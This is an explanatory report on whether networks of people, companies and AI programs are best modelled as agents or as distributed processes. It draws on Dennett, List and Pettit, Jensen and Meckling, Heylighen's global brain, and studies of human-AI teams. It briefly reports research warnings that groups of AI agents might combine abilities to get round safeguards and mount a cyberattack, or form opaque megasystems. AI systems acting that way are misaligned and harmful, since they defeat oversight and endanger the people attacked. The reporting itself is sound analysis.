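# Should combined human and machine information systems be modelled as agents or as distributed processes?

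## The question and its terms

A combined human and machine information system is a network of people, institutions and software, including AI, whose joint activity produces results that no member produces alone. An example is a company whose staff, managers and AI programs set prices together. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers disagree about how to model such a network. Some treat it as an agent with its own goals, some treat it as a distributed process that nobody steers, and others use whichever model predicts better in a given case.

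Suppose a chain of electrical shops sets its prices as follows. The chain's buyers enter what each product cost. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, read competitors' websites every night and propose new prices. A regional manager must approve any cut of more than ten per cent, and her bonus depends on how many units her region sells. In March the price of washing machines falls by twelve per cent in every town where a certain rival has a shop.

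One explanation of the price cut is that the company wants market share, believes its rival is short of cash, and is trying to push it out of the market before the summer. The other explanation is that the company's programs found a lower price on the rival's website and were set to undercut it. The cut exceeded ten per cent, so the proposal went to the managers, who approved it because their bonuses reward volume. This second explanation doesn't require the company to want market share, or anyone in it to have an opinion about the rival's future.

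Both explanations fit the March price cut, but they lead to different predictions. If the company wants market share, switching off the pricing programs should not end the campaign, because the managers will turn to free delivery or longer guarantees. If the bonus scheme and the instruction to undercut produced the cut, changing both should stop it.

### Agents, processes and intelligent groups

An agent is something whose behaviour we can predict well by assuming that it has goals and beliefs and acts on them. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a somewhat stricter definition, in which an agent must have states that encode how the world is, states that encode how it would like the world to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. In the electrical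 chain, the sales database and forecasts might serve as beliefs and the annual targets as goals.

The word "agent" has other meanings that cause confusion here. For economists, an agent is usually someone who acts on another person's behalf, as a manager does for shareholders. Software companies call a program an "AI agent" when it can carry out a task by itself. A firm may contain many agents in both senses without itself being an agent in List's sense.

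A distributed process is a pattern of events produced by many interacting parts and best explained by the rules, roles and incentives that link them. The economists Jensen and Meckling described companies this way in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They called the firm a legal fiction that allows the law to treat an organisation as an individual. In their account, the firm is a web of contracts with employees, suppliers, customers and creditors, through which people with conflicting aims reach some balance. The firm's behaviour is then an outcome of that process, like a price on an exchange. They remarked that people seldom think of the wheat market as an individual but often think of organisations as persons with intentions.

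Jensen and Meckling assume that every individual in their analysis pursues his or her own interest as well as possible. So a process can consist entirely of agents, and the dispute is only about whether the whole process is also an agent.

Even their comparison with a market, their standard example of something without intentions, is open to dispute. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) lists groups to which people might intuitively ascribe agency even though the groups have no leader or no common objective. The list includes an improvising jazz ensemble and a market of buyers and sellers.

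Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, whether or not the group has goals of its own. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, take their definition from the editorial that opened the journal *Collective Intelligence*. By that definition, collective intelligence occurs wherever entities "collectively, but not necessarily cooperatively, act in ways that seem intelligent". The group can include software, and De Liddo and colleagues write of AI as adding "machine actors to the network". They also use the term "contested collective intelligence" for work on problems where disagreement is part of the problem, so the members of the group need not share an aim.

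A group can be good at solving problems without wanting anything. In 1906 visitors to an English livestock fair paid to guess the weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton later found that the middle guess was within one per cent of the right answer. Each visitor wanted a prize, but the crowd as a whole had no goal, and ascribing one to it would not have helped anyone predict what it would do. The electrical chain may likewise forecast demand better than any of its employees or programs could alone, but this would be evidence only of collective intelligence, not of a collective goal. Nor does having a goal show that a group is intelligent, since a group can pursue one stubbornly and be very bad at achieving it.

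A collective agent is a group that can be treated as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues ascribe collective agency to a group when they can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. List's examples are firms, courts, universities and states. He excludes pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because attributing a common goal to them explains nothing. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They act together and may share intentions, but in his view the individuals remain the agents. Many networks of people and software would not meet this standard, even if their members cooperated closely.

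### Dennett's three stances

Much of the debate about whether a group is "really" an agent goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) compared three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. From the physical stance, an observer works from the machine's physical condition and the laws of nature. There are far too many variables to predict moves this way, but it can predict breakdowns, such as a flooded computer failing to reply. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that every part does its job. Someone who knows the program can then work out the next move by following its instructions.

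The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good. The observer credits the computer with a goal (checkmate) and information about the board, then asks which move would be most rational. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program, and that a human player's best hope of beating them was to treat them as intelligent opponents.

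All three stances yield predictions about the electrical chain:

- **Physical stance:** if a digger cuts the cable to the data centre tonight, tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's.
- **Design stance:** if a buyer enters a higher cost for a kettle, the kettle's price will rise overnight, because the program adds a fixed margin to cost.
- **Intentional stance:** if the rival opens a shop in Leeds, the company will find some way to make its own Leeds shop more attractive.

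The prediction about Leeds is vague about means, and Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, counts this as a strength. He writes that nobody can use the intentional stance to predict a stock trader's exact orders, but we can be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today. In his four-step procedure, the observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants.

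Applied without restriction, the procedure would count everything as an agent. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power, because the observer already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

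Jørgensen and colleagues describe the same problem mathematically. They represent an agent's goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In their main version, something is an agent if it always chooses what gives the highest expected utility. If the function assigns the same number to every outcome, all choices tie for best, so anything counts as an agent, whatever it does. They note that such a description never makes a false prediction, but only because its predictions rule nothing out.

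An analyst who says what a company wants must therefore at least name the goal beforehand, and the goal must rule out some actions. If she explains March's price cut by a desire for market share and April's price rise by a desire for profit, she is treating the company like the lectern.

Dennett's stances do not correspond exactly to the two models of a combined system. Someone who models a company as a distributed process takes the design stance towards its approval rules and job descriptions. But she takes the intentional stance towards its managers, because a bonus only works on a person who wants money. She does not take that stance towards the company itself. A process also does not need a designer, since the rules of a market may have accumulated over centuries without anyone planning the result.

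Dennett thought a person could consistently change stance to suit their role. He recommended the intentional stance to someone playing against a computer, the design stance to someone redesigning it and the physical stance to someone repairing it. A competitor of the electrical chain might do well to think about what the company wants, while a consultant reforming its pricing would think about bonuses and instructions. These different roles may explain some of the dispute over which model to use, but not all of it, because the two models also predict different effects from changing the bonus.

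### What the system is, what predicts it and what is safe to assume

People who argue about whether a company is an agent are often answering different questions. Some are asking what a company is, others which model best predicts its behaviour, and others which model is safest to act on, given how much harm a mistake would do.

List argues that if a property is indispensable for explaining a thing's behaviour, the thing probably has that property. So if social scientists cannot make sense of some organisations without ascribing goals to them, there is a provisional case that these organisations really are agents. He compares this with gravity, which people accept as real because it is indispensable to physics. His evidence includes the economic theory of the firm, which models companies as rational actors that maximise profit.

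Jensen and Meckling had drawn the opposite lesson from the same theory. They called it a theory of markets that treats the firm as a "black box" and doesn't explain how the conflicting aims of the people inside could produce maximum profit. Their account of the firm in terms of contracts was meant to explain this. If such an account can explain everything that the company's supposed goals explain, then ascribing goals to the company is only a convenience and List's first premise fails. It seems unlikely that one answer holds for every organisation, and List claims agency only for those where the ascription is indispensable.

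In 1971 Dennett wrote that his definition does not say that such systems really have beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict. But by 1981 he held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. He argued that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact, so belief is not a matter of taste. Jørgensen and colleagues are more reserved, offering rational, goal-driven behaviour as a starting point for a formal test without claiming that it fully captures the concept of agency. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, uses Dennett's stances as a working test of whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency* he admits that he does not yet have a satisfactory answer to what separates a real "superagent" from a number of agents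 who happen to be together.

A model that usually predicts less well can still be the right one to act on, if ignoring it when it is correct would do enough harm. Suppose a regulator thinks it 90 per cent likely that high prices in a town come from two pricing programs reacting to each other, and 10 per cent likely that a company is pursuing high prices by any means it can find. If overlooking a determined company would do twenty times as much harm as guarding against one that does not exist, she should take the precautions (0.1 × 20 is more than 0.9 × 1). Other probabilities or harms could reverse the answer. Jørgensen and colleagues warn of a risk of this kind, that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that no member has. For example, a group of AI agents could combine individually harmless abilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

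The choice of model also affects whom people hold responsible. Jensen and Meckling thought it "seriously misleading" to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility, because by their definition a firm is not the kind of thing that can have one. In *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling’s Definition*, Gindis interprets the definition as a response to American conditions in the early and mid-1970s and traces how the two men used it after joining the public debate on corporate responsibility. This history is a reason to separate the claim about what firms are from claims about what anyone may demand of them, though it does not make the definition wrong.

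We can predict a company by its goals without deciding whether it is conscious or has moral status (whether its treatment matters for its own sake). Dennett took the intentional stance towards chess computers without any view about whether they were conscious or were moral agents. List accepts that corporations and states are agents, but in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018) he argues tentatively, against the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that they have no conscious experience. He also distinguishes agency from moral agency, which is more demanding, although he thinks that some companies and AI systems might be moral agents and hold limited rights.

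### Where the two models part

The agent model needs a goal that stays fixed long enough to base predictions on, and a mixed group may not have one. In the electrical chain, the owners may want profit and the managers volume, while the pricing programs optimise for whatever objective their developers gave them. List replies that disagreement among members does not count against a group's agency as long as treating the group as an agent remains indispensable. That depends partly on how members' preferences, judgements or beliefs are combined into one set for the group, which is called aggregation and is the subject of a mathematical dispute.

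Other parts of the dispute depend on observation. When circumstances change, a group of AI agents, or a company in which people and software work together, might pursue the same common goal by new means, or it might simply follow its incentives. Results from a small team may not apply to larger networks, and some writers discuss networks as large as a "global brain" made up of all people, institutions and machines.

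The choice of model also affects how people approach alignment, which means making what a system pursues or brings about agree with what the people concerned want. On the agent model, reformers try to change the goals of the whole. On the process model, the whole has no goals to change, so they have to work on institutions, the lasting roles and rules that shape how members deal with one another. A third approach is to align each member and hope that the result is good. In the electrical chain, the first task would fall to the board, the second to whoever writes the bonus scheme, and the third to the developers of the pricing programs. Using the wrong model could lead reformers to put their effort into the wrong task, and the damage would depend on whether anyone noticed in time to change course.

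## Proposals to describe people, institutions and AI as one collective intelligence

The first detailed proposals to treat people, institutions and machines as one thinking system took their model from biology. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) describes human society and its technology as a living creature whose cells are people, and Stock means this as more than a metaphor. He includes machines in the creature and compares them with shells and teeth, which are not alive but count as parts of an animal because its cells deposited them. He likens the mass media, which carry information, to the creature's consciousness, and libraries to its memory.

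In his review *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, the roboticist Hans Moravec explains Stock's argument through an evolutionary precedent. About half a billion years ago, some single-celled organisms became so specialised and dependent on one another that they turned into animals, with lifetimes and abilities that no cell had. Stock thinks transport and communication did something similar to people during the twentieth century.

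Stock also comes close to giving the whole a purpose. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Metaman*, the creature constantly monitors itself and its surroundings and is slowly responding to global warming, overpopulation and the need to replace fossil fuels. But a slow response is compatible with almost anything that might happen to the climate, so as a prediction it is not much better than saying, as in Dennett's example, that a lectern wants to stay where it is. Another reviewer, Patric Hedlund, cited the wars in Yugoslavia as evidence against Stock's optimism and doubted that the creature's awareness would keep it from destroying itself.

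### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician in Brussels, makes a more careful claim. His 1995 paper with Donald Campbell concluded that humanity cannot yet be seen as a superorganism and that serious obstacles stand in the way, according to Principia Cybernetica's annotated bibliography, *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) asks whether it is useful to model society as if it were an organism, rather than whether it strictly is one. He calls this the "collective stance", a borrowed term. It resembles Dennett's intentional stance but assumes less, since an organism need not have beliefs. He compares society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can also survive alone.

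Heylighen defines the global brain, the nervous system of this superorganism, as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact over the internet. Its parts are people, documents and programs. The links between documents matter most because learning is supposed to happen there.

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, complained that Web authors added every link by hand, although nobody could survey millions of pages well enough to link them sensibly. They proposed adapting Hebb's rule from neuroscience, by which concepts that people often use together become more strongly connected in the brain. Links would strengthen or weaken depending on how many readers followed them.

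Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tried this on a small network made of the 150 most frequent English nouns. Each noun had its own page, which listed ten other nouns, and visitors clicked on the one they associated most strongly with the title. The links began with small random strengths. Suppose a visitor goes from "mind" to "idea" and then to "theory". The program applies three rules:

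- **Frequency:** the two links the visitor followed, from "mind" to "idea" and from "idea" to "theory", each gain 1.
- **Transitivity:** the link from "mind" to "theory" gains 0.5, because the visitor got from one to the other with a single stop between.
- **Symmetry:** the reverse links, from "idea" to "mind" and from "theory" to "idea", each gain 0.3. Only the second of the two experiments used this rule.

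The program then re-sorts each noun's links and shows the ten strongest. If enough visitors take the same route, "theory" appears on the page for "mind", where people can choose it directly and give it the full point. If they ignore it, other words move above it in the ranking. Transitivity and symmetry thus add candidate links, and frequency determines which ones stay on the page. New shortcuts can build on earlier ones, so a single link can eventually replace a long path.

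Each experiment drew more than 600 people, who made about ten choices each on average. At the start, the list for "mind" began with "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices across the whole network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The words in the second network formed nine recognisable groups, such as time, space and society. The groups in the two networks overlapped by 76 per cent, although the networks had started from different random links. Bollen and Heylighen say that two runs are too few to prove that the result is stable.

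The method also favoured whatever was already popular. Visitors tended to pick words near the top of a list, so a link gained strength partly because of its position. In the first experiment, almost every path ended in one cluster of closely linked nouns, and the words outside it got few visits and stayed poorly connected. The symmetry rule reduced this problem by creating paths back out of the cluster.

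The network learned to match its lists to what people associate, but it learned nothing about what to do. Bollen and Heylighen point out that a brain guides behaviour towards goals and corrects its knowledge by the effects, while the Web of 1996 only stored information. Their three rules add neither ability. The instructions defined a good link for visitors, and the program never checked whether a link had helped anyone. The network shows collective intelligence without a goal, as did the crowd that guessed the weight of the ox, although its visitors influenced one another through the lists.

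Heylighen and Bollen also wanted the Web to do a kind of thinking. In their example, a man whose dog keeps licking the mirror searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror". Each word passes some of its activation along its links, in proportion to their strength. This activates "animal", "touching" and "glass" too, and the search finds a page about animals that like to touch glass. People would also become nodes. When the Web detected a contradiction or a gap in its knowledge, it would send a question to whoever was most likely to know the answer, and people who never answered might lose the right to ask questions.

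They were noncommittal about goals. They argued that people lose little by sharing knowledge, but that a superorganism would also need one set of values drawn from all its members, and they thought it impossible to predict whether this would come about. By 2007 Heylighen had proposed the market as a substitute for this shared set of values. If a commodity becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the shortage shrinks, much as shivering restores body temperature. He calls the satisfaction of demand the market's goal and says that nobody controls it, since demand comes from all consumers and supply from all producers. He derives the superorganism's overall goals from the public's combined demand in the same way.

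Jensen and Meckling could accept this argument and still call the market a process, because buyers and sellers pursuing their own interests are enough to explain the correction. Heylighen also concedes that markets produce speculative bubbles and pollution, which only a government outside the market can correct. If so, consumers' combined demand can't be all that the superorganism wants.

Many readers have objected that a superorganism sounds totalitarian. Heylighen answers that distributed control works best when the members differ and decide for themselves. For example, an ant colony finds more food if some ants leave the trail. He still expected a global consensus on values, but Ronfeldt (2025) observes in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* that global networks have not had that unifying effect and that separate, competing superorganisms now look more likely.

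The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) has since extended the idea to AI services. She argues that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network, and warns that AI services from different companies may organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" to which the usual alignment techniques don't apply. Her worry is that nobody could foresee or correct what a megasystem does, whether or not it has goals.

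### Groups of people and computers

Thomas Malone, who founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, mostly works on groups small enough to study. His book *Superminds* (2018) sorts them by whether they make decisions through hierarchies, votes, markets, a community's shared norms or, where none of these exists, sheer power. Information moves as orders, ballots, prices or gossip, depending on the group. Computers can join any of these groups as tools, assistants, peers or managers.

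Malone and Michael Bernstein, introducing the *Handbook of Collective Intelligence* (2015), likewise require only that a group's actions "seem" intelligent. They chose the word deliberately, because an observer cannot judge whether a group acts intelligently without assuming some goal for it. The electrical chain's price cuts, described in the previous section, may look clever to an observer who assumes the company wants market share and stupid to one who assumes it wants profit. Malone therefore treats a group's goals as the observer's assumptions, whereas List allows that a group can have goals of its own.

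*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the parts. It describes a group of people and AI systems as a network with three layers, which have the same nodes but different links. In a hospital pharmacy, for instance, a program's warning that two drugs interact travels through the information layer. The pharmacist's decision to change the prescription belongs to the cognition layer, which covers remembering, interpreting and deciding. She and the dispensing robot are linked in the physical layer when she takes a different box from it. Events in one layer can trigger events in another, as the warning does here.

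A node can also stand for a whole group, if the group behaves as a single entity or others treat it as one. The pharmacy might be a dozen nodes in a study of prescribing errors and a single node in a study of drug shortages. Cui and Yasseri write that the system's goal may diverge from its members' goals, and that coordination is then needed, but they do not say where the system's goal comes from. In the pharmacy, it could simply be the task the hospital sets. They also admit that the links in the cognition layer are hard to determine, which makes the diagram hard to test.

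They use "collective intelligence" more narrowly than this report does, reserving it for groups whose members interact and adapt to one another. They use "wisdom of crowds" for methods like Galton's, which average independent guesses.

### Two proposals from 2025

Cui and Yasseri treat AI as a new kind of member in human groups. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, proposes collective intelligence as the alternative to AI. He argues that AI research, from Herbert Simon's early programs to neural networks, has always modelled intelligence on the autonomous individual of Locke and Kant. He says large language models don't fit this view because they are statistical models of what people have written on the Web. Their intelligence is spread over the people who wrote the text and the machines that process it. Halpin prefers the approach of the computing pioneers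 Licklider and Engelbart, who saw computers as a way to combine human and non-human intelligence.

Halpin doesn't want this collective intelligence to have one goal. He thinks AI already serves to manage people and preserve existing power, and that applying cybernetics to society as a whole prevents social change. He prefers what the anthropologist Arturo Escobar calls the pluriverse, a world with room for many ways of life, which is nearly the opposite of the consensus Heylighen hoped for. The weak point in Halpin's argument is the step from where a model's abilities come from to how it behaves. Even if millions of people wrote the text it learned from, a company can still run the finished model as one program for its own purposes. Halpin's complaint about a technocratic elite seems to assume that this happens.

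In a talk at Harvard in November 2025, Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, called corporations, democracies, religions and cultures superintelligences that have existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he compared superintelligence with Gaia, James Lovelock's picture of the Earth as a self-regulating system of living things and their environment. Weyl sees AI as one more way to map and extend human relationships. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

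Weyl emphasises two kinds of information flow. The first is carefully chosen feedback, as when Japanese car makers after the Second World War told line workers enough about the whole production process for them to improve their own step. The second is common knowledge, which everyone has, everyone knows that everyone has, and so on. Weyl blames social media for eroding it and praises Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people where opposing camps agree.

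Self-regulation can look like purpose, and critics of Lovelock accused him of giving the planet foresight. He and Andrew Watson replied in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet covered in daisies. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, white ones reflect it and cool the planet, and each kind spreads when the temperature suits it. The temperature stays steady as the sun grows brighter, although nothing in the model aims to keep it steady. If Weyl's corporations and democracies regulate themselves in this way, they need no goals of their own. Weyl says that they help large communities achieve goals, but those could be the members' goals.

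### Whether human groups have a general ability

None of this shows that a combination performs better than its parts. The best-known evidence for an ability that belongs to groups comes from Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of the two studies a single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance. They called this factor *c*, after the *g* factor of individual intelligence tests. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15). Cui and Yasseri report that it was higher in groups that included more women, shared the talking more equally and had members who read other people's feelings well.

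Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) could not reproduce this pattern. In three studies with 312 people, the members' individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the share of women had the predicted effect. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-analysed earlier data and found only weak evidence for a single factor. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which depended more on how the members worked together than on their individual skill. The pooled sample is by far the largest, but Woolley and Malone co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check.

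Even if *c* is real, it measures a group relative to other groups, so a group could score high and still do worse than its smartest member working alone.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Malone (2024) carried out a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse (Hedges' *g* = −0.23) than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI tended to help when people alone had done better than the AI, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI had done better, presumably because someone less accurate than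 a program has trouble knowing when to overrule it.

Cui and Yasseri cite studies in which mixed teams beat all-human teams, as the meta-analysis also found. This finding is easy to confuse with evidence that mixed teams beat AI alone. In a later experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. People working alone with the model matched pairs working without it. This shows that AI can stand in for a colleague, but not that a person with AI beats AI alone, because no condition tested the model by itself.

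Most of the systems in the meta-analysis are now obsolete, so its average is weak evidence about current ones. The pattern behind the average may last longer, and if so, people will improve on the machine's judgement in fewer tasks as models get better.

Comparing an all-AI team with a single agent raises a similar problem, because the team usually does more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026) removed that advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving both the same limit on "thinking tokens", the pieces of text a model writes while reasoning. They used four models and two sets of questions that require linking several facts in sequence. They compared the single agent with five kinds of team: a chain of workers, workers on parallel subtasks, a panel with roles such as sceptic and fact-finder, a debate, and several independent answers with a judge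 to choose between them.

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent correct, compared with 38.8 per cent for debate, the best kind of team. At 10,000 tokens the gap had nearly closed, with the single agent at 42.6 per cent and the panel at 42.3. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Debate beat the single agent in some comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it scored 47.0 per cent against 41.9 on the harder questions at 5,000 tokens, but Tran and Kiela treat such gaps as within statistical uncertainty.

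They support the result with a theorem. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team writes on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing tells about another. Messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material that went into them. A single agent with access to *C* could always write the same messages to itself and apply the same final rule, so the best it can do is at least as good as the best the team can do.

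The theorem assumes that the agent makes full use of what it reads, which real models do not do. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the text with random tokens, the single agent was still ahead of the chain of workers, but at 70 per cent the chain did clearly better. The two also failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the chain was right on 72. The single agent scored 33 per cent and the chain 29. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39, but no such judge exists, and this approach would need twice the computing.

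For networks that include people, a more important assumption is that one member could read everything. In the electrical chain, a manager may know that roadworks have closed the street outside her shop, and the pricing programs may have data on what the rival charged last night. Neither piece of information is derived from the other, so the inequality does not prevent the manager and the programs from choosing a better price together than either could alone. Tran and Kiela's experiments also left out tools and people. They are evidence against splitting one model's work among copies of itself for this kind of question, but they do not show that teams are useless.

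### Which proposals imply an agent

Performance does not settle whether the whole is an agent, so the proposals have to be sorted by where they locate the goal.

| Proposal | Where the goal of the whole comes from | Model it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Stock's Metaman | The creature monitors itself and responds to threats | Agent |
| Heylighen and Bollen's learning Web (1996) | Users' choices shape the links; whether shared goals follow is undecided | Process, with an agent possible later |
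| Heylighen's superorganism (2007) | Combined public demand, with nobody in control | Agent in its vocabulary, process in its mechanism |
| Malone's groups | The observer assumes one in order to judge performance | Open |
| Cui and Yasseri's layers | The system has one, of unstated origin | Open |
| Halpin's collective intelligence | No single goal, and he does not want one | Process |
| Weyl's comparison with Gaia | Feedback keeps the system stable | Open, closer to a process |

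Heylighen's superorganism is the hardest to classify. If a government fixes the price of bread and shops run short, people queue, barter and buy from smugglers. Demand is then met by other means, much as an agent would try other ways to reach a goal. But the hunger of individual buyers is enough to predict the queues and the smuggling. By List's standard, the market would count as an agent only if it did something that its members' wants and the rules of exchange didn't explain.

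## The case for treating the system as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that companies, courts and political parties can be agents with beliefs and goals of their own, but that markets can't. An organisation that has to give consistent answers will sometimes end up with a view that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit infer that this view belongs to the organisation itself. A review of their 2011 book *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as a rejection of "eliminativism", the position that group agents don't really exist.

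### The discursive dilemma

The argument grew out of a puzzle about courts. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* takes an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence, or if someone forced the appellant to confess. Judge A accepts only the first ground, judge B accepts only the second, and judge C accepts neither. A vote on the retrial passes two to one. But if the judges vote on the two grounds separately, each fails two to one, and the court has no reason to grant the retrial.

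Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, and it can arise in any group that votes on connected questions. Suppose the three directors of the electrical chain are deciding whether to buy a rival's shops in Leeds. They agree to buy if and only if the shops would make a profit (P) and the bank would lend the money cheaply (Q).

| Director | P: the shops would make a profit | Q: the bank would lend cheaply | P and Q: so buy the shops |
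|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the company adopted all three results, the chairman could not explain to a shareholder why it refuses to buy shops that it considers both profitable and affordable.

The board therefore has to overrule a majority somewhere. It could vote only on P and Q and let the decision follow, which is called the premise-based procedure. The company would then buy the shops although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If the board instead voted only on the purchase, the company would stay out of Leeds, but to be consistent it would have to deny P or Q, even though a majority accepts each.

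With a third requirement, the company can even adopt a view that no director holds. Suppose the directors also insist that the shops' staff must be willing to stay, and that Anna now doubts only the profit, Ben only the loan and Carla only the staff. Each requirement passes two to one, so the premise-based procedure commits the company to a purchase that all three directors think is a mistake. List mentions this as the extreme case.

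List and Pettit don't think anything mysterious happens here, since the directors' opinions and the voting procedure still fix the result. Their point is that the company's view on the purchase doesn't depend only on what the directors think about the purchase. It also depends on what they think about profits and loans, and a board with the same opinions but another procedure could decide the opposite. An outsider who asked each director "Are you for buying?" would get two noes and predict wrongly. She would do better to treat the company as something that accepts P and Q and draws the conclusion. (List and Pettit have also proved that no rule that weighs all members equally and settles each proposition separately, in the same way, can always avoid such conflicts.)

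### What a group needs besides consistent views

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) argues that an agent must keep pursuing its goals when circumstances change. Consistency alone is not enough, because a committee can reach consistent conclusions once and then disband. He counts a simple robot as an agent because it looks for overturned bottles and cups on a table and stands them up, adjusting its movements to the size, shape and position of each one. He does not count a sunflower, which turns towards the sun but can do little else.

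His example of a group that fails this test is some strangers on a beach who form a human chain and save a drowning child. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what such helpful people would come up with. A company, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans that continue to work when the staff change.

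Pettit's other conditions are that the members go along with what the group requires of them, and that they follow either an authorised spokesperson or a voice they construct through some procedure. The group can then make commitments and keep them. Going along need not be voluntary. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still goes along in this sense, provided he can foresee that his work contributes to what the company does.

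Ants and bees do not meet this condition, since they act more or less mechanically. Yet Pettit accepts that a colony or hive pursues goals much as a single animal does. He thinks humans could not form a group agent in that way, because we regard what we do for a group as our own action, for which others can hold us responsible.

He writes only about groups of people, so he does not say how to classify the electrical chain's pricing programs. If the programs are unaware that they are contributing to a company, they look more like equipment than members. But an ant colony can pursue goals even if its ants are unaware of contributing to it, so mechanical parts would not stop the chain from being an agent. The chain might be organised partly like a corporation and partly like an ant colony. Philosophers have started to work on such cases. The programme of the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial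 Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

### Companies as artificial intelligence

In 2021 List went further and proposed that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence. He argues that agency can run on biological "hardware" in animals, electronic hardware in robots and social hardware in companies. He borrows Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that work like computations. The directors' premise-based procedure is an example of social software, and a computer could run it just as well.

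Companies and AI systems both tend to collect information from several sources and combine it. Each, as a whole, has to meet some standards of rationality and revise its beliefs when new information comes in. List expects the boundaries between the three kinds of hardware to blur, and gives "technologically augmented social systems" as an example. If he is right, it makes little difference to a company's agency whether an analyst or a program prepares its sales forecast, as long as the forecast guides its decisions in the same way.

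List also points out a difference between corporations and AI systems. A corporation is made up of people and cannot act unless some of them act. An AI system's designers only cause it to exist, and once it is running it may need little or no human input. He therefore thinks AI systems could become even more autonomous than corporations.

His account of agency is stricter than Dennett's, because he treats successful prediction only as good evidence that a thing has states that work as beliefs and goals. An investigator of the electrical chain therefore has more to check. If the annual targets are the company's goals, changing them should change what the company does. If everyone ignores the targets and follows the bonus scheme, the targets are not the company's goals, however well they match its behaviour.

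List extends the likeness to responsibility. An entity is fit to be held responsible if it can judge right and wrong and respond to its judgements, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. A company can meet these conditions, for instance through a compliance department or an ethics committee where outsiders can raise objections. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them too, though he says early systems don't come close.

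List wants regulators to allow powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. Autonomous AI systems would have to meet the same standard or have legal representatives who take on the responsibility, so that nobody can escape blame by saying the algorithm did it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that moral competence is too much to ask of AI systems, because it is technically difficult to achieve and there are other ways to check their quality.

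### Agents made of agents

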